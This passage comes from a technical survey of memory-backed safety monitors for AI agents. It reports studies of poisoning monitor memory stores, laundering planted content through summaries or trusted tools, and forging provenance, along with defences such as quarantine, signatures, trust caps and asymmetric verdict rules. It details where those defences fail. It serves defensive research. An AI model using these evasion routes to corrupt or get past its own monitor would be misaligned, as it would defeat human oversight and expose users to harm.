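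Contradictions may also arrive more slowly for false rules that approve harmful actions than for those that refuse harmless ones. Users have a reason to complain when the monitor refuses harmless work, but someone who benefits from a harmful approval will say nothing, so the operator has to learn about the harm some other way. LiSA supports a higher threshold for "allow" rules, which would suit this difference. At 0.8, for example, a rule would need 13 supporting reports with none against. Kim and colleagues did not establish how well separate thresholds work, because most rules in their simulation gathered enough evidence to pass easily.

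### What Membrane stores

Membrane's memory consists of cells, each based on a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. In one example from Choi and colleagues, a user claiming to be a researcher asks where traffickers sell ivory without being caught. The harmless counterpart asks where to photograph elephants legally. The resulting cell lists conditions for blocking or permitting a request. It also records the kind of persuasion used, so it can match a request that takes the same approach to a different subject.

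After each pair of requests, a planning model decides whether to create, update or delete a memory cell, or make no change. A second model writes the content, and ordinary software rejects anything that has the wrong format or duplicates an existing cell. When a new request arrives, a search finds similar cells and another model, the critic, discards those that seem irrelevant. The monitor then reads the remaining cells and gives its verdict.

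The design also allows a comparison of cases with rules. Choi and colleagues built the memory in stages and tested each stage on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and on harmless counterparts that they generated. The figures are averages over the original requests and six jailbreak methods, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the monitor.

| What the memory held | Missed-harm rate | False refusal rate |
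|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Raw past requests and verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| General conditions for blocking only | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Conditions for blocking and permitting, learned from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |

The monitor caught far more disguised requests when it used general conditions instead of raw cases, but it also refused more harmless ones. Adding conditions for allowing requests and learning from pairs removed most of those extra refusals. The comparison may be unfair to raw cases, because the raw-case version seems to have stored the monitor's own verdicts, including its mistakes.

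### Two attackers with two aims

Choi and colleagues let Membrane learn from 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then poisoned its memory. The weaker attacker controlled the feedback but could not see inside the system, so every planted item had to pass through the normal learning process. The stronger attacker knew the format of the memory cells and could write them directly. In separate tests, each attacker tried to make the monitor refuse harmless requests or allow harmful ones. The poison rate was 10% or 20%, apparently of all cells in the memory.

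| Attacker's access | Poison rate | False refusal rate when the aim was refusals | Missed-harm rate when the aim was approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Feedback only | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Feedback only | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Direct write access | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Direct write access | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Direct write access, planted cells down-weighted | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
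| Direct write access, planted cells down-weighted | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Full write access tripled the false refusal rate, from 10.8% to 32.1%, but no attack raised the missed-harm rate above 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for the clean monitor. Choi and colleagues don't give the number of test cases, but all the percentages fit 240 harmful and 240 harmless requests. If that is right, the clean monitor missed five harmful requests and no attack raised that number above six. With so few misses, the true clean rate could be nearly 5%, and a small effect could easily go undetected. The increase in false refusals would be 51 requests, far too many to be explained by chance.

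The increase in false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% under the feedback attack is harder to interpret. It would mean 11 more refusals, but the clean false refusal rate also differed between the two halves of the experiment, at 10.8% in one and 5.0% in the other. At a 20% poison rate, false refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2% even when the feedback attacker was trying to get harm approved. Corrupted feedback may therefore make the monitor more cautious whatever the attacker wants, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

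Rising refusals don't prove that someone has poisoned the memory. In 12 separate tests where no one was poisoning it, Membrane kept learning while it handled a jailbreak method it had not seen before, and false refusals rose in 11 of them. The largest rise was from 5.1% to 17.0%, in an AgentHarm test with persuasive requests, where missed harm fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

The planted cells probably reached more requests than Choi and colleagues describe. They write that planted cells appeared in at most 9.2% of the sets of cells retrieved for requests. A planted cell can only affect a request that retrieves it, so 9.2% of requests could not account for a rise of 21 percentage points in refusals. The figure makes more sense as a share of individual cells. Membrane retrieves five cells for each request, so there would be on average almost one planted cell for every two requests before the critic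 removed any. The critic removed only 44% of the planted cells in that test, so an operator could not rely on it to clean up a corrupted store.

Poisoning a retrained monitor can do much more damage. *Rapid Poison* reports results for a safety classifier retrained on collected attacks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier wrongly flagged up to 100% of targeted harmless requests in one attack and missed up to 96% of jailbreaks in another.

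### Why refusals rose and missed harm did not

Choi and colleagues attribute the low missed-harm rate to the monitor using retrieved cells as background while still making its own decision, so a planted cell cannot determine the verdict by itself. But this applies whether the attacker wants refusals or approvals, so something else must explain the difference between the two.

The model's prior probably explains part of this imbalance, and may also have contributed to the similar one found in the label-flipping test on Class-RAG. HarmBench requests are plainly harmful, whereas a slight influence from corrupted examples may be enough to make the monitor misclassify a harmless request that looks slightly suspicious.

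The other cells in the store may matter too. Membrane had learned from 80 harmful requests, so a new harmful request would often retrieve genuine cells containing reasons to block it, and a planted cell had to compete with those. An ordinary harmless request resembles fewer of the stored attacks, so a planted cell on the same topic may face little competition. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it follows from the earlier calculation, in which nearby genuine items limit the places left for planted ones.

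The harmful requests in the poisoning test also seem to have been easy. The clean monitor missed 2.1% of them, compared with an average of 9.1% across the jailbreaks and original requests in the main experiments. Without its memory, the monitor missed more than half of those harder requests, so many of its correct refusals depended on the stored cells. A corrupted memory might do more damage on such requests. The poisoning test also used general harms, so its low missed-harm rate may not hold for a firm's private rules.

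### What down-weighting does

Membrane ranks each cell by its similarity to the request multiplied by an authority weight, which is normally 1. For the last two rows of the poisoning table, Choi and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.1 for unvetted cells, those that had bypassed the normal learning process. No planted cell then reached the monitor, and false refusals returned to the level seen with clean memory.

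The arithmetic shows why this worked so completely. Membrane converts the cosine similarity between a request and a cell, which runs from −1 to 1, into a score from 0 to 1 and then applies the weight w:

$$\text{rank} = w \cdot \frac{1+\cos(x,m)}{2}$$

With w = 0.1, even a planted cell identical to the request scores only 0.1. A trusted cell would score lower only if its cosine similarity to the request were below −0.8, which is very unlikely for two pieces of ordinary text. So if the store has enough trusted cells to fill the available places, a weight of 0.1 has practically the same effect as deleting the unvetted cells.

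An operator who applied this weight to every unvetted item would get the same protection, but new lessons would have no effect until someone had checked them. Membrane instead automatically gives full weight to cells that come through the normal learning process, so the defence does nothing against the attacker who works through feedback. The defence also assumes that someone with write access to the store cannot change the weights.

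### The attacker that Choi and colleagues left out

Neither of Membrane's attackers knew the instructions the monitor follows when it reads a cell. Choi and colleagues say they did not model an attacker who has both those instructions and access to the store, and who could exploit the permitting side of the cells. They leave that threat to access control and monitoring.

The gap matters most for monitors that supervise agents. There, a cell can include a condition under which an action is safe even though it resembles an attack. The monitor is instructed to allow any request that clearly matches such a condition, so a stored item can influence its decision much more than background information would. Choi and colleagues ran their poisoning tests on HarmBench, where cells do not normally have this field. The missed-harm rates in the table therefore provide little evidence about the part of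 the memory that could most directly get a harmful action approved.

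## Deciding what may enter the store

Down-weighting protected Membrane from planted cells that had bypassed its normal learning process, but not from cells that came through it. The normal route into a store therefore needs checks of its own. A sensible order is:

1. Record who or what produced the text and the label.
2. Hold the item in quarantine, where the monitor cannot retrieve it.
3. Get the label from a source that the monitored agent cannot influence.
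4. Check the format and look for duplicates with fixed rules.
5. Cap how much any one source can contribute.
6. Admit the item with a trust level.

The order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. Capping a source's contributions requires a record of the source, and a label check comes too late if the monitor has already used the item. The steps come from several systems, most of which protect task agents and have been tested only by their designers. There seems to be no published test of all six steps together on a monitor.

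### Recording where an item came from

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item's text and label, and how each arrived. Quarantine, caps and trust levels all depend on it, though it doesn't stop poisoning by itself. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) stores four fields with each memory: the agent that wrote it, the connection it came through, the agent's trust score at the time and a list of later changes. A monitor's store also needs separate provenance records for the text and the label, because a known customer's complaint can attach a label to text from a stranger's email.

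Software outside the model has to fill in these fields, because otherwise an attacker can write that a manager approved the item. Under the rule in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a phrase such as "user-confirmed" has no authority unless the recorded metadata supports it.

Signatures make stored records harder to forge. In the design from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), every legitimate write carries a code computed with a secret key, and a program outside the model discards any record whose code is missing or wrong. Someone who breaks into the database without the key can't add a usable item. The operator has to protect the keys, and the monitored agent should not hold a key that lets it sign labels. The check covers only stored records, so false content can still arrive in a tool's output.

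A signature shows who wrote an item, but not where its content came from. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) ran three scripted attacks on an agent's memory. Signatures stopped the attack in which an outsider added an entry without a registered key. They did not stop the other two, in which planted material reached the agent and the entry carried a valid signature. In one of these, the agent had first summarised the material. Also tracking which earlier items had influenced each new one blocked all three attacks. The scripts did not use a live model, so they show that the logic works but not how often such attacks would succeed.

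Tracking influence is difficult when a model rewrites text. MemLineage can use a second model to give each link between an old item and a new one a weight from 0 to 1. It passes on an untrusted label only if the weight is above a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the weight before it. The fourth and fifth links then have weights of

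$$0.9 \times 0.7^{3} \approx 0.31, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.7^{4} \approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label would survive four rewrites and disappear at the fifth. An item with no link above the threshold counts as trusted by default, so an attacker who can make the links look weak can remove an item's untrusted label.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested three forms of what the paper calls laundering on eight models: the agent summarises planted text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items appear to confirm one another. Laundering led to the attacker's chosen action 68% of the time with no defence and 47% with a defence modelled on MemLineage. In a smaller test, Louck changed the default so that items of unclear origin counted as untrusted. This stopped the attacks that used summaries, but 74% of those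 through a trusted tool still worked, and the agent could no longer carry out any legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

Louck's own design sets an item's authority by the channel it arrives through, and anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* gives a similar rule for individual claims. If S(q) is the set of sources supporting a claim q, and A is authority, then

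$$A(q) \le \min_{o \in S(q)} A(o)$$

A claim that rests on both a manager's instruction and a stranger's web page has no more authority than the web page. None of the attacks in Louck's benchmark succeeded against the channel-based design.

That result assumes correct channel labels. A strict rule also needs a way to promote good information that arrives through a low-trust channel, since otherwise almost nothing from live traffic could enter the store. Louck allows promotion when two independent trusted sources confirm a value, or when the user authorises the specific action. Removing this option cut task success from 96% to 77%.

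The design needs changes before it can protect a monitor. It blocks consequential actions such as payments, but untrusted text can still influence the agent's answers, and Louck reports that this bias remained high. A monitor's verdict is an answer, so the operator has to keep untrusted items out of the prompt altogether.

### Quarantine and an independent label

Quarantine stores an item where the monitor's search program can't reach it, so a single bad event can't influence the next verdict. This delays the item's use, which gives up some of the speed that made a store attractive. After a new jailbreak, staff can shorten the wait by writing the first examples themselves, since a dozen or so may be enough for the monitor to retrieve them reliably.

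*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict quarantine for an agent's untrusted memory. A separate model with no tools searches the memory, and the main agent receives only a reference to each item, which reveals nothing about its contents. A person or a checking model must approve the exact text before the agent can read it. No attack succeeded on a benchmark in which planted memories lie dormant until a later session. Jiang and colleagues also used the proof checker Lean to prove that untrusted text can influence the agent only through what this approval step displays, but the proof doesn't cover whether the person or model decides correctly.

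Quarantine fails if reviewers approve items without reading them, or if a reviewing model obeys instructions hidden in an item. An approval can also outlast the reason for it. In PerMIT, a user's approval is limited to an exact value and a particular tool, but not to a task or period. If a user approved an accountant's address for the annual audit, the agent could still use that address with the same tool after the audit ended.

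The label should come from a source the monitored agent can't influence. For the office monitor, this could be a register of authorised recipients that the agent can't edit. The agent then can't supply its own approval, and a customer can't set a label just by complaining. Sunil and colleagues suggest a similar check for their health-records agent, in which any claim that a patient's record has moved would be compared with a database that nobody can alter.

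Independent labels take staff time, and many judgements, such as whether a message amounts to harassment, can't be checked against existing records. A human reviewer can decide these cases, but the review is an independent check only if the reviewer looks at the original evidence instead of the agent's account of it.

### Fixed checks and caps

Ordinary code can check that an item has a permitted label, contains every required field and has no stray text where a date or name should be. It can also reject exact copies. These checks take little compute and stop malformed items and crude floods, but they miss paraphrases. Matching by similarity catches more paraphrases but may discard useful examples, because a store needs pairs of cases that look alike and have different labels. A new item should never overwrite an old one automatically, as can happen in AGrail, because an attacker could plant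 a near-copy to remove a good example.

A cap limits how many items one source can contribute on one topic. A cap on a source's share of the whole store is too loose, since even 1% of a store of 10,000 is 100 items. Suppose the monitor retrieves k examples, each source may contribute c items per topic, and the attacker controls a sources. The attacker can then fill at most

$$\min(k,\ a c)$$

slots. With k = 4 and c = 1, one account can fill one slot, while four accounts can fill all four. Like counting sources instead of reports, the cap is weak against spare accounts and can hold back a diligent reviewer.

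PerMIT lets each identity endorse a shared item only once, and the item needs a minimum number of endorsements before other users can rely on it without checking it themselves. A qualifying rejection freezes the item's promotion and triggers a vote among the next eligible users who need it, so one hostile user can't delete good items by rejecting everything. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, none of the directly planted items gained enough endorsements.

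### Trust based on wording

An item's trust level determines whether, and how readily, the monitor may retrieve it. An attacker can word an item to sound reliable, so a model's judgment of how reliable it sounds is a poor basis for setting that level. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) had a model score statements by how confidently they were phrased. False statements in an authoritative style scored 0.96 out of 1, while hedged ones scored 0.25.

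Sunil and colleagues tested a more elaborate score in January 2026. It combined a model's rating of an item's safety and relevance with checks for dangerous code, known attack phrases and agreement with the dataset's correct answers. They sent 101 poisoned queries to a health-records agent in tests where the same model served as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, none of which scored above 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect 1.0, although 54 were poisoned.

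Moving the threshold would not have helped. On Gemini, the 54 poisoned memories and the 28 harmless ones had the same score, so any threshold would admit or reject them together. On GPT-4o-mini, the memory would have stayed empty at any threshold above 0.4. Sunil and colleagues describe the result as a "confidence filter" that let well-phrased attacks through because the model had high confidence in them.

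Louck tested a range of thresholds on three models and found a similar problem. A model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the system blocked memories that reached the threshold. The test used 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded, of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
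| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | 27 |
| 100 | 45 | 27 |

The only threshold that blocked every attack also blocked all legitimate work, because laundered items and legitimate notes both read as harmless and their scores overlapped.

A store could also judge writers by their past behaviour. Bhardwaj's system lowers an agent's score when its writes contradict earlier ones, receive flags or arrive in sudden bursts, and blocks writes from any agent whose score is below 0.3. In a simulation, one agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began planting false content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to block it, but only after it had planted some items. The system also records the writer's score at the time with each memory, so the first planted items would carry a high score. Contradictions may be slow to appear, since a planted example on a topic with no other items has nothing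 to contradict.

### Capping trust by origin

Trust based on origin is harder to game because an attacker who controls the text does not automatically control the record of how it arrived. To raise the score, the attacker has to take over a trusted channel or account, or get a trusted tool to pass the text on. Singh combines origin with wording in the rule

$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

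where provenance is the trust score of the channel and content is the score for the wording. Doubtful wording can lower an item's trust, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's score. A planted statement with scores of 0.2 for provenance and 0.96 for content gets 0.2. Averaging the two would give it 0.58.

Singh simulated a memory in which four trusted statements supported a true value. An attacker then added false statements through a channel with a trust score of 0.2. The table shows how often the memory adopted the false value, with 400 trials per figure.

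| How the memory resolved conflicts | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The min rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection has a limit, which follows from the way the memory updates. When there are two possible values, a statement with trust r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r/(1 − r). After m planted statements, the odds of the false value are

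$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{m}$$

At r = 0.2, the factor is 0.25, so each planted statement makes the false value less likely. At 0.5, the factor is 1 and the statements have no effect. At 0.55, it is about 1.22, and fifty statements multiply the odds of the false value by about 23,000. That would outweigh four honest statements with a trust of 0.9 each, whose combined factor is 6,561. Singh's results fit this pattern. The defense protected fully up to a channel trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

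The same arithmetic also harms honest users. If twenty customers reported through a low-trust channel that a rule had changed, their reports would increase this memory's confidence that the rule had not changed. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An operator could avoid the worst of this by giving low-trust reports no weight in the store and asking a reviewer to investigate when several agree.

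Singh gave each channel the correct trust score in advance, and the simulation had no language model reading the examples, so its figures don't measure how often a monitor would miss harm. The rule also depends on an item keeping its low trust score as it passes through other tools. When false content passed through a trusted tool and took on its high score, attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Singh explains that preventing this would require software that tracks the original source through every such tool, but leaves building it to future work.

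An operator also has to decide how much to trust users. PerMIT, MemLineage and Louck's design all treat a user's input as trusted because they aim to protect the user from outsiders. A safety monitor often has to protect other people from the user. In that case, users' requests and complaints belong in a lower tier, and only reviewers and records that users can't change should have trusted status.

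### A zero that depends on correct marking

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, included origin in a score that decides which memories a small device should keep. The score for a memory m is its estimated value minus its estimated harm, divided by its size:

$$\rho(m) = \frac{V(m) - \lambda H(m)}{b(m)}$$

Here V is value, H is harm, b is the size in bytes, and λ is the weight given to harm. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, which depends on where the memory came from, how often the agent has reinforced it across sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction.

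Planted items succeeded about 80% of the time without the provenance term. None succeeded when it was included, whether the attacker planted two items or fifteen. An attacker writes planted items to look useful, which gives them a high value score, so a memory that keeps whatever seems useful will keep them too.

Wu and colleagues call this zero "structural rather than statistical" because the gate scored every planted item below its threshold. The result therefore holds only while the software marks every planted item as untrusted. When the attacker forged the origin to make planted items look like the agent's own, the success rate rose to 30% with fifteen items. In a test on real devices that shared memories over a wireless link, 2% to 3% of attacks succeeded even with the provenance term.

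Occasional marking errors add up. If the software wrongly marked each planted item as trusted 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of fifteen would get through is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 0.26$$

The gate also used signals other than origin. Honest and planted memories from other devices both counted as external, and the gate separated them partly by how much they read like instructions. But a planted example for a monitor can be an ordinary case with a wrong label and no instructions. Wu and colleagues tested small task agents, so the zero they reported is weak evidence that the same gate would stop mislabelled safety cases.

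### Three sources of examples

An operator can avoid some of these problems by choosing where examples come from.

| Source | Who supplies the text and label | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated set | Staff | Outsiders can't write to it directly | Slow to grow and update |
| Cases synthesised offline | A model working from a fixed dataset | Covers many harms before deployment | Lacks an organisation's private rules |
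| Live traffic with separate feedback | Users and agents supply text, and an independent source supplies labels | Matches the monitor's real work | Outsiders can influence the text |

Curated sets can be as small as GuardAgent's few hand-written demonstrations. They suit rare but serious actions, for which the store may hold few other genuine examples. But they can cover only problems that staff have already seen or thought of.

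*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) generates its store offline from AgentAlign, a dataset of 4,956 harmful agent tasks and 13,793 others. A model disguises the harmful tasks in several ways, compares each with the three most similar harmless ones, and writes a prohibition paired with an exemption. On AgentHarm, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this raised refusals of harmful tasks from 21.6% to 89.2% and refusals of harmless tasks from 0% to 9.1%. Without the exemptions, the system refused 94.3% of harmful tasks but also 25.0% of harmless ones. The improvement was smaller on GPT-5, which refused 69.3% of harmful tasks without SafeHarbor and 84.9% with it.

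Neither users nor the monitored agent can add to a store like this during deployment. Someone could still corrupt the store by altering the source dataset. Liu and colleagues did not test poisoning. A general dataset also lacks details specific to a firm, such as which accountant may receive its customer records.

Live traffic can supply those local cases. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 1,024 tasks and gave the safety system feedback after each one. The system updated its stored guidance, which included examples, rules and permissions, and used the changes only on later tasks. With fixed guidance, 28.4% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome and the agent completed 43.8%. With updates, unsafe outcomes fell to 18.0% and task success rose to 75.2%, with no retraining of the guard model. On 300 separate test tasks, the updated system produced unsafe outcomes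 on 7.7%, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had a guard but no stored guidance.

The feedback came from the benchmarks' official graders, which the agent could not influence. These results show how much a safety system can learn from independent labels, but anyone deploying such a system still has to find a source for them. Cheng and colleagues did not test what happens when the feedback is wrong.

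SafeCoEvo also strips task identifiers and exact samples from its stored guidance, so that the system learns general lessons instead of memorising tasks. An operator who does the same will need to keep those details in a separate provenance record to trace a bad rule to the events behind it.

The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't show which source of examples is better. A store can combine sources, using curated examples for rare and serious actions, synthetic ones for general harms, and live cases for the local rules that the other two don't cover.

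### One log entry from start to finish

In the earlier case, the user complained about the refused email to the outside accountant. This time, the software turns the log entry into a candidate example, with "allow" as the proposed label, instead of storing the case straight away.

The system first records where the text and the label came from. The accountant's email is the least trusted source, so the text starts in the lowest trust tier. The example then goes into quarantine, and the monitor keeps refusing similar requests, so the user loses time if the complaint is right.

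A reviewer ignores the complaint's wording and looks up the accountant in the contract register, which the agent can't edit. The register lists a contract that covers customer records until the end of March. The reviewer writes a new version of the case using only facts from the register, labels it "allow", and adds the purpose and the end date. The agent's original text, along with anything hidden in it, stays in quarantine.

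Fixed checks confirm that the new version has a valid label and date. A similarity search finds an older example in which the monitor refused to send a customer list to a personal email address. The software keeps both because the difference between them is useful. It also confirms that this user has no other examples about the accountant, so the cap does not apply. The example enters the store in the reviewer's tier with its full history.

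Now suppose the firm ended the contract last month and nobody updated the register. The reviewer is genuine, the signature is valid, and the register is the right place to look, so the example passes every check even though its label is false. Jiang and colleagues state this limit for PerMIT, where trust refers to provenance and authorisation, "not factual correctness". A second source, such as the manager responsible for the contract, might catch the mistake, but a payment system that copies its data from the register would repeat it.

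High trust can make this kind of error last longer. If a customer or junior employee later reports that the contract has ended, the report can't outweigh the reviewer's example because it comes through a lower-trust channel. The end date limits how long the monitor relies on the false approval only if the software stops retrieving the example after that date.

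## Limiting the influence of retrieved examples

The office monitor's store now holds a false permission for the accountant, backed by a genuine reviewer and a valid signature. Some bad items will get past any admission check, so a monitor also needs protection when the software builds the monitor's prompt. Most measures weaken a bad example's influence, but how much depends on the model. Splitting the store and taking a vote goes further, because it comes with a proof that up to a certain number of bad items cannot change a verdict.

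### Choosing which examples appear together

The four cases most similar to a request may all have the same label, which can lead a model to disregard the other label. Reserving two places for each label prevents this, and it limits an attacker who wants a harmful request approved to the two "allow" places. The protection is partial, because a model may follow the example closest to the request, as Class-RAG's classifier did. If all the genuine examples near the request are refusals, the software also has to use less similar "allow" examples, which may have little to do with the request.

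Balanced examples can make a model more accurate but also more sensitive to wrong labels. Kang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared two programs that retrieved example tweets to help Llama 2 7B detect hate speech. One returned mostly harmless tweets and the other a more even mix. With correct labels, the model's accuracy was 59.5% with the mostly harmless examples and 71.4% with the mixed ones. With half the labels flipped, it fell to 52.9% and 55.8% respectively, so the drop was more than twice as large with the mixed examples.

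The software can also limit each source to one example per prompt. If the prompt has four places for examples, one account then controls at most a quarter of the examples the monitor reads. This is better for a diligent reviewer than a cap at admission, because all the reviewer's examples stay in the store. An attacker with several accounts can still fill several places.

The number of near-copies in a prompt also needs a limit. To build a defence called DARD, Yu and colleagues altered 7,293 examples with the typos and synonyms that attackers use to disguise a case. The model misclassified 16,206 of the resulting versions, and the researchers added these to the pool with the correct labels. At first, most of the examples retrieved for a case were versions of the same original, which reduced accuracy and robustness. The final system therefore allows only one version of each example in a prompt.

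On average across three kinds of disguised cases, DARD helped Llama 2 7B judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Retrieval program | Accuracy lost to disguises, no defence | With DARD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy on undisguised cases changed by less than three points. The 15% improvement reported in the paper's abstract seems to compare DARD using SBERT with an undefended system using BM25. When both systems used the same retriever, the gain was about 30 points with SBERT and 11 with each of the other retrievers.

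Yu and colleagues did not test DARD against planted demonstrations or flipped labels, so it is not a proven defence against poisoning. It could help an attacker, because DARD would make about two altered copies of each planted example in the original pool, and the search program might retrieve any of them. An operator using DARD should generate altered copies only from vetted examples.

### Relevance and authority

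A separate model can discard retrieved examples that do not apply to the case, as Membrane's critic does. When Choi and colleagues removed the critic, the average missed-harm rate on HarmBench rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, while false refusals fell from 3.5% to 2.6%. But attackers write planted examples to fit the case, so these can pass a relevance check, which does not test whether an example's label is right.

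The monitor's instructions can also describe retrieved examples as past cases that may contain mistakes and give the written policy precedence. Choi and colleagues credit this "non-authoritative context" for Membrane's low missed-harm rate under attack. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the effect, because their ablation removed four other parts of the system and not this one. The earlier label-swapping experiments suggest that wording will not always be enough, since written definitions helped a great deal on some tasks and barely at all on others.

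Treating examples as background also weakens the honest ones, which matters most for a firm's private rules.

### Correcting suspect labels

Kang and colleagues also tested five ways of handling wrong labels, assuming that the operator has a clean set equal to 10% of the training data. Four of them train a small classifier on the clean set and use it either to replace every label, to mark each label as high or low confidence, to drop doubtful examples, or to move doubtful examples to the start of the prompt, where they tend to have less influence. In the fifth method, rectification, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model takes all ten demonstrations together and outputs a corrected list of labels.

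The table shows some of the results for hate speech with GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and examples chosen by similarity. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Treatment of the labels | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubtful examples dropped | 61.5 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| Doubtful examples placed first | 69.7 | 66.1 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
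| Rectification | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

Rectification kept accuracy nearly constant regardless of how many labels were wrong. Reordering did better when few labels were wrong, but it was less dependable. On a paraphrase task with no wrong labels, it lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 52.7%, which Kang and colleagues attribute to an unreliable classifier. Rectification also raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on hate speech across the noise levels from 63.7% to 70.2%.

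The corrected labels were often wrong. With 10% of the hate-speech labels flipped, rectification produced the right label 95.1% of the time, roughly halving the errors. On film reviews with five possible ratings, it was right only 67.3% of the time, although 90% of the labels it started with were correct.

Label correction can make a mostly clean store worse. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a corrector that is right 95% of the time would leave about 5% wrong. An operator would do better to send the labels the corrector disputes to a reviewer than to overwrite them. The experiment also used random label flips. Label correction doesn't fix altered text that has correct labels, and a corrector can't apply a firm's private rules unless its clean set covers them.

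### Comparing with the zero-shot verdict

An operator can run the monitor a second time with no stored examples and compare the verdicts. If they differ, the examples changed the verdict. The comparison works best when feedback cannot change the underlying model. Kim and colleagues, for instance, keep LiSA's model fixed, so poisoned reports can't affect its verdict without examples.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested a similar comparison on an assistant that answers questions about a fictional company's policies. A legitimate user planted one false policy in a memory with 20 genuine entries. The system answered each question with and without the memory, and used the memory-free answer if the two disagreed. The attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials. With no defence and a smaller memory, it succeeded in 93.3% of 15 trials.

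Part of this success may come from ignoring the memory. Sharma explains that the model had no information about the company's policies, so the check always flagged the false answer. A true policy would presumably trigger the same disagreement if the model had no information about it. A monitor that always used its zero-shot verdict would be hard to poison, but it would also get no benefit from its stored examples.

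### An asymmetric rule

A better rule treats the two kinds of disagreement differently. Stored examples may turn an "allow" into a "refuse" whatever their source, but they may overturn a refusal only with support from trusted examples. Let T be the trusted part of the store M. In the notation used earlier, the monitor allows a case x only if

$$G(x \mid R_k(x,T)) = \text{allow} \quad\text{and}\quad G(x \mid R_k(x,M)) = \text{allow}$$

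The monitor therefore runs once with only trusted examples and once with all examples. If no trusted example is similar enough to the case, the first prompt contains no examples, and that run gives the zero-shot verdict.

| Trusted examples only | All examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Allow | Refuse | Refuse, or hold for review |
| Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

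No untrusted item can enter the first prompt, so none can turn a refusal based on that prompt into an approval. As long as the trusted set T is clean, the missed-harm rate can't exceed that of a monitor using trusted examples alone. The software has to search T separately, because untrusted items could push trusted ones out of the prompt in a joint search.

Louck showed that an attacker can fake agreement between items, so trust has to come from an item's recorded origin. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences that look for agreement among memories. These defences work against a few planted items but fail when there are enough to become the consensus.

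The argument for an asymmetric rule is that users are less likely to report wrong approvals than wrong refusals, and that a wrong approval is often harder to undo, as when an email full of customer records has already been sent. The rule would also help with the outdated contract, because a junior employee's report could stop the email until someone checks.

Wrongly refusing an action can sometimes do more harm than wrongly allowing it. If a hospital's monitor stops a doctor from seeing a patient's allergies, for example, the refusal could injure the patient. An operator should therefore choose the direction of the rule separately for each type of action, and some urgent actions may need immediate human review instead of a default refusal.

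Even without an attacker, the rule leaves some false refusals uncorrected. Suppose a monitor with only its general policy refuses 8% of harmless requests, and honest corrections from users would lower that to 3%. If reviewers have approved only enough corrections to achieve half that improvement, the rate is 5.5%. For a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day, that is 250 more wrong refusals a day than if every correction took effect at once. The problem is greatest for local permissions.

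An attacker can also use the asymmetric rule to force refusals, since anyone who can write to the store can add examples that make the monitor more cautious. The rule would not have prevented the tripling of false refusals in the poisoning test on Membrane.

To reduce this abuse, the monitor could respond to an untrusted warning by holding the action for review instead of refusing it. Untrusted warnings could also expire after a day unless a reviewer confirms them. The operator could cap how many actions are held because of one source's warnings, and require warnings from two independent sources before holding an action that a current trusted example clearly permits. These limits give reviewers more work, and an attacker with many accounts could still flood them.

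### Partition and vote

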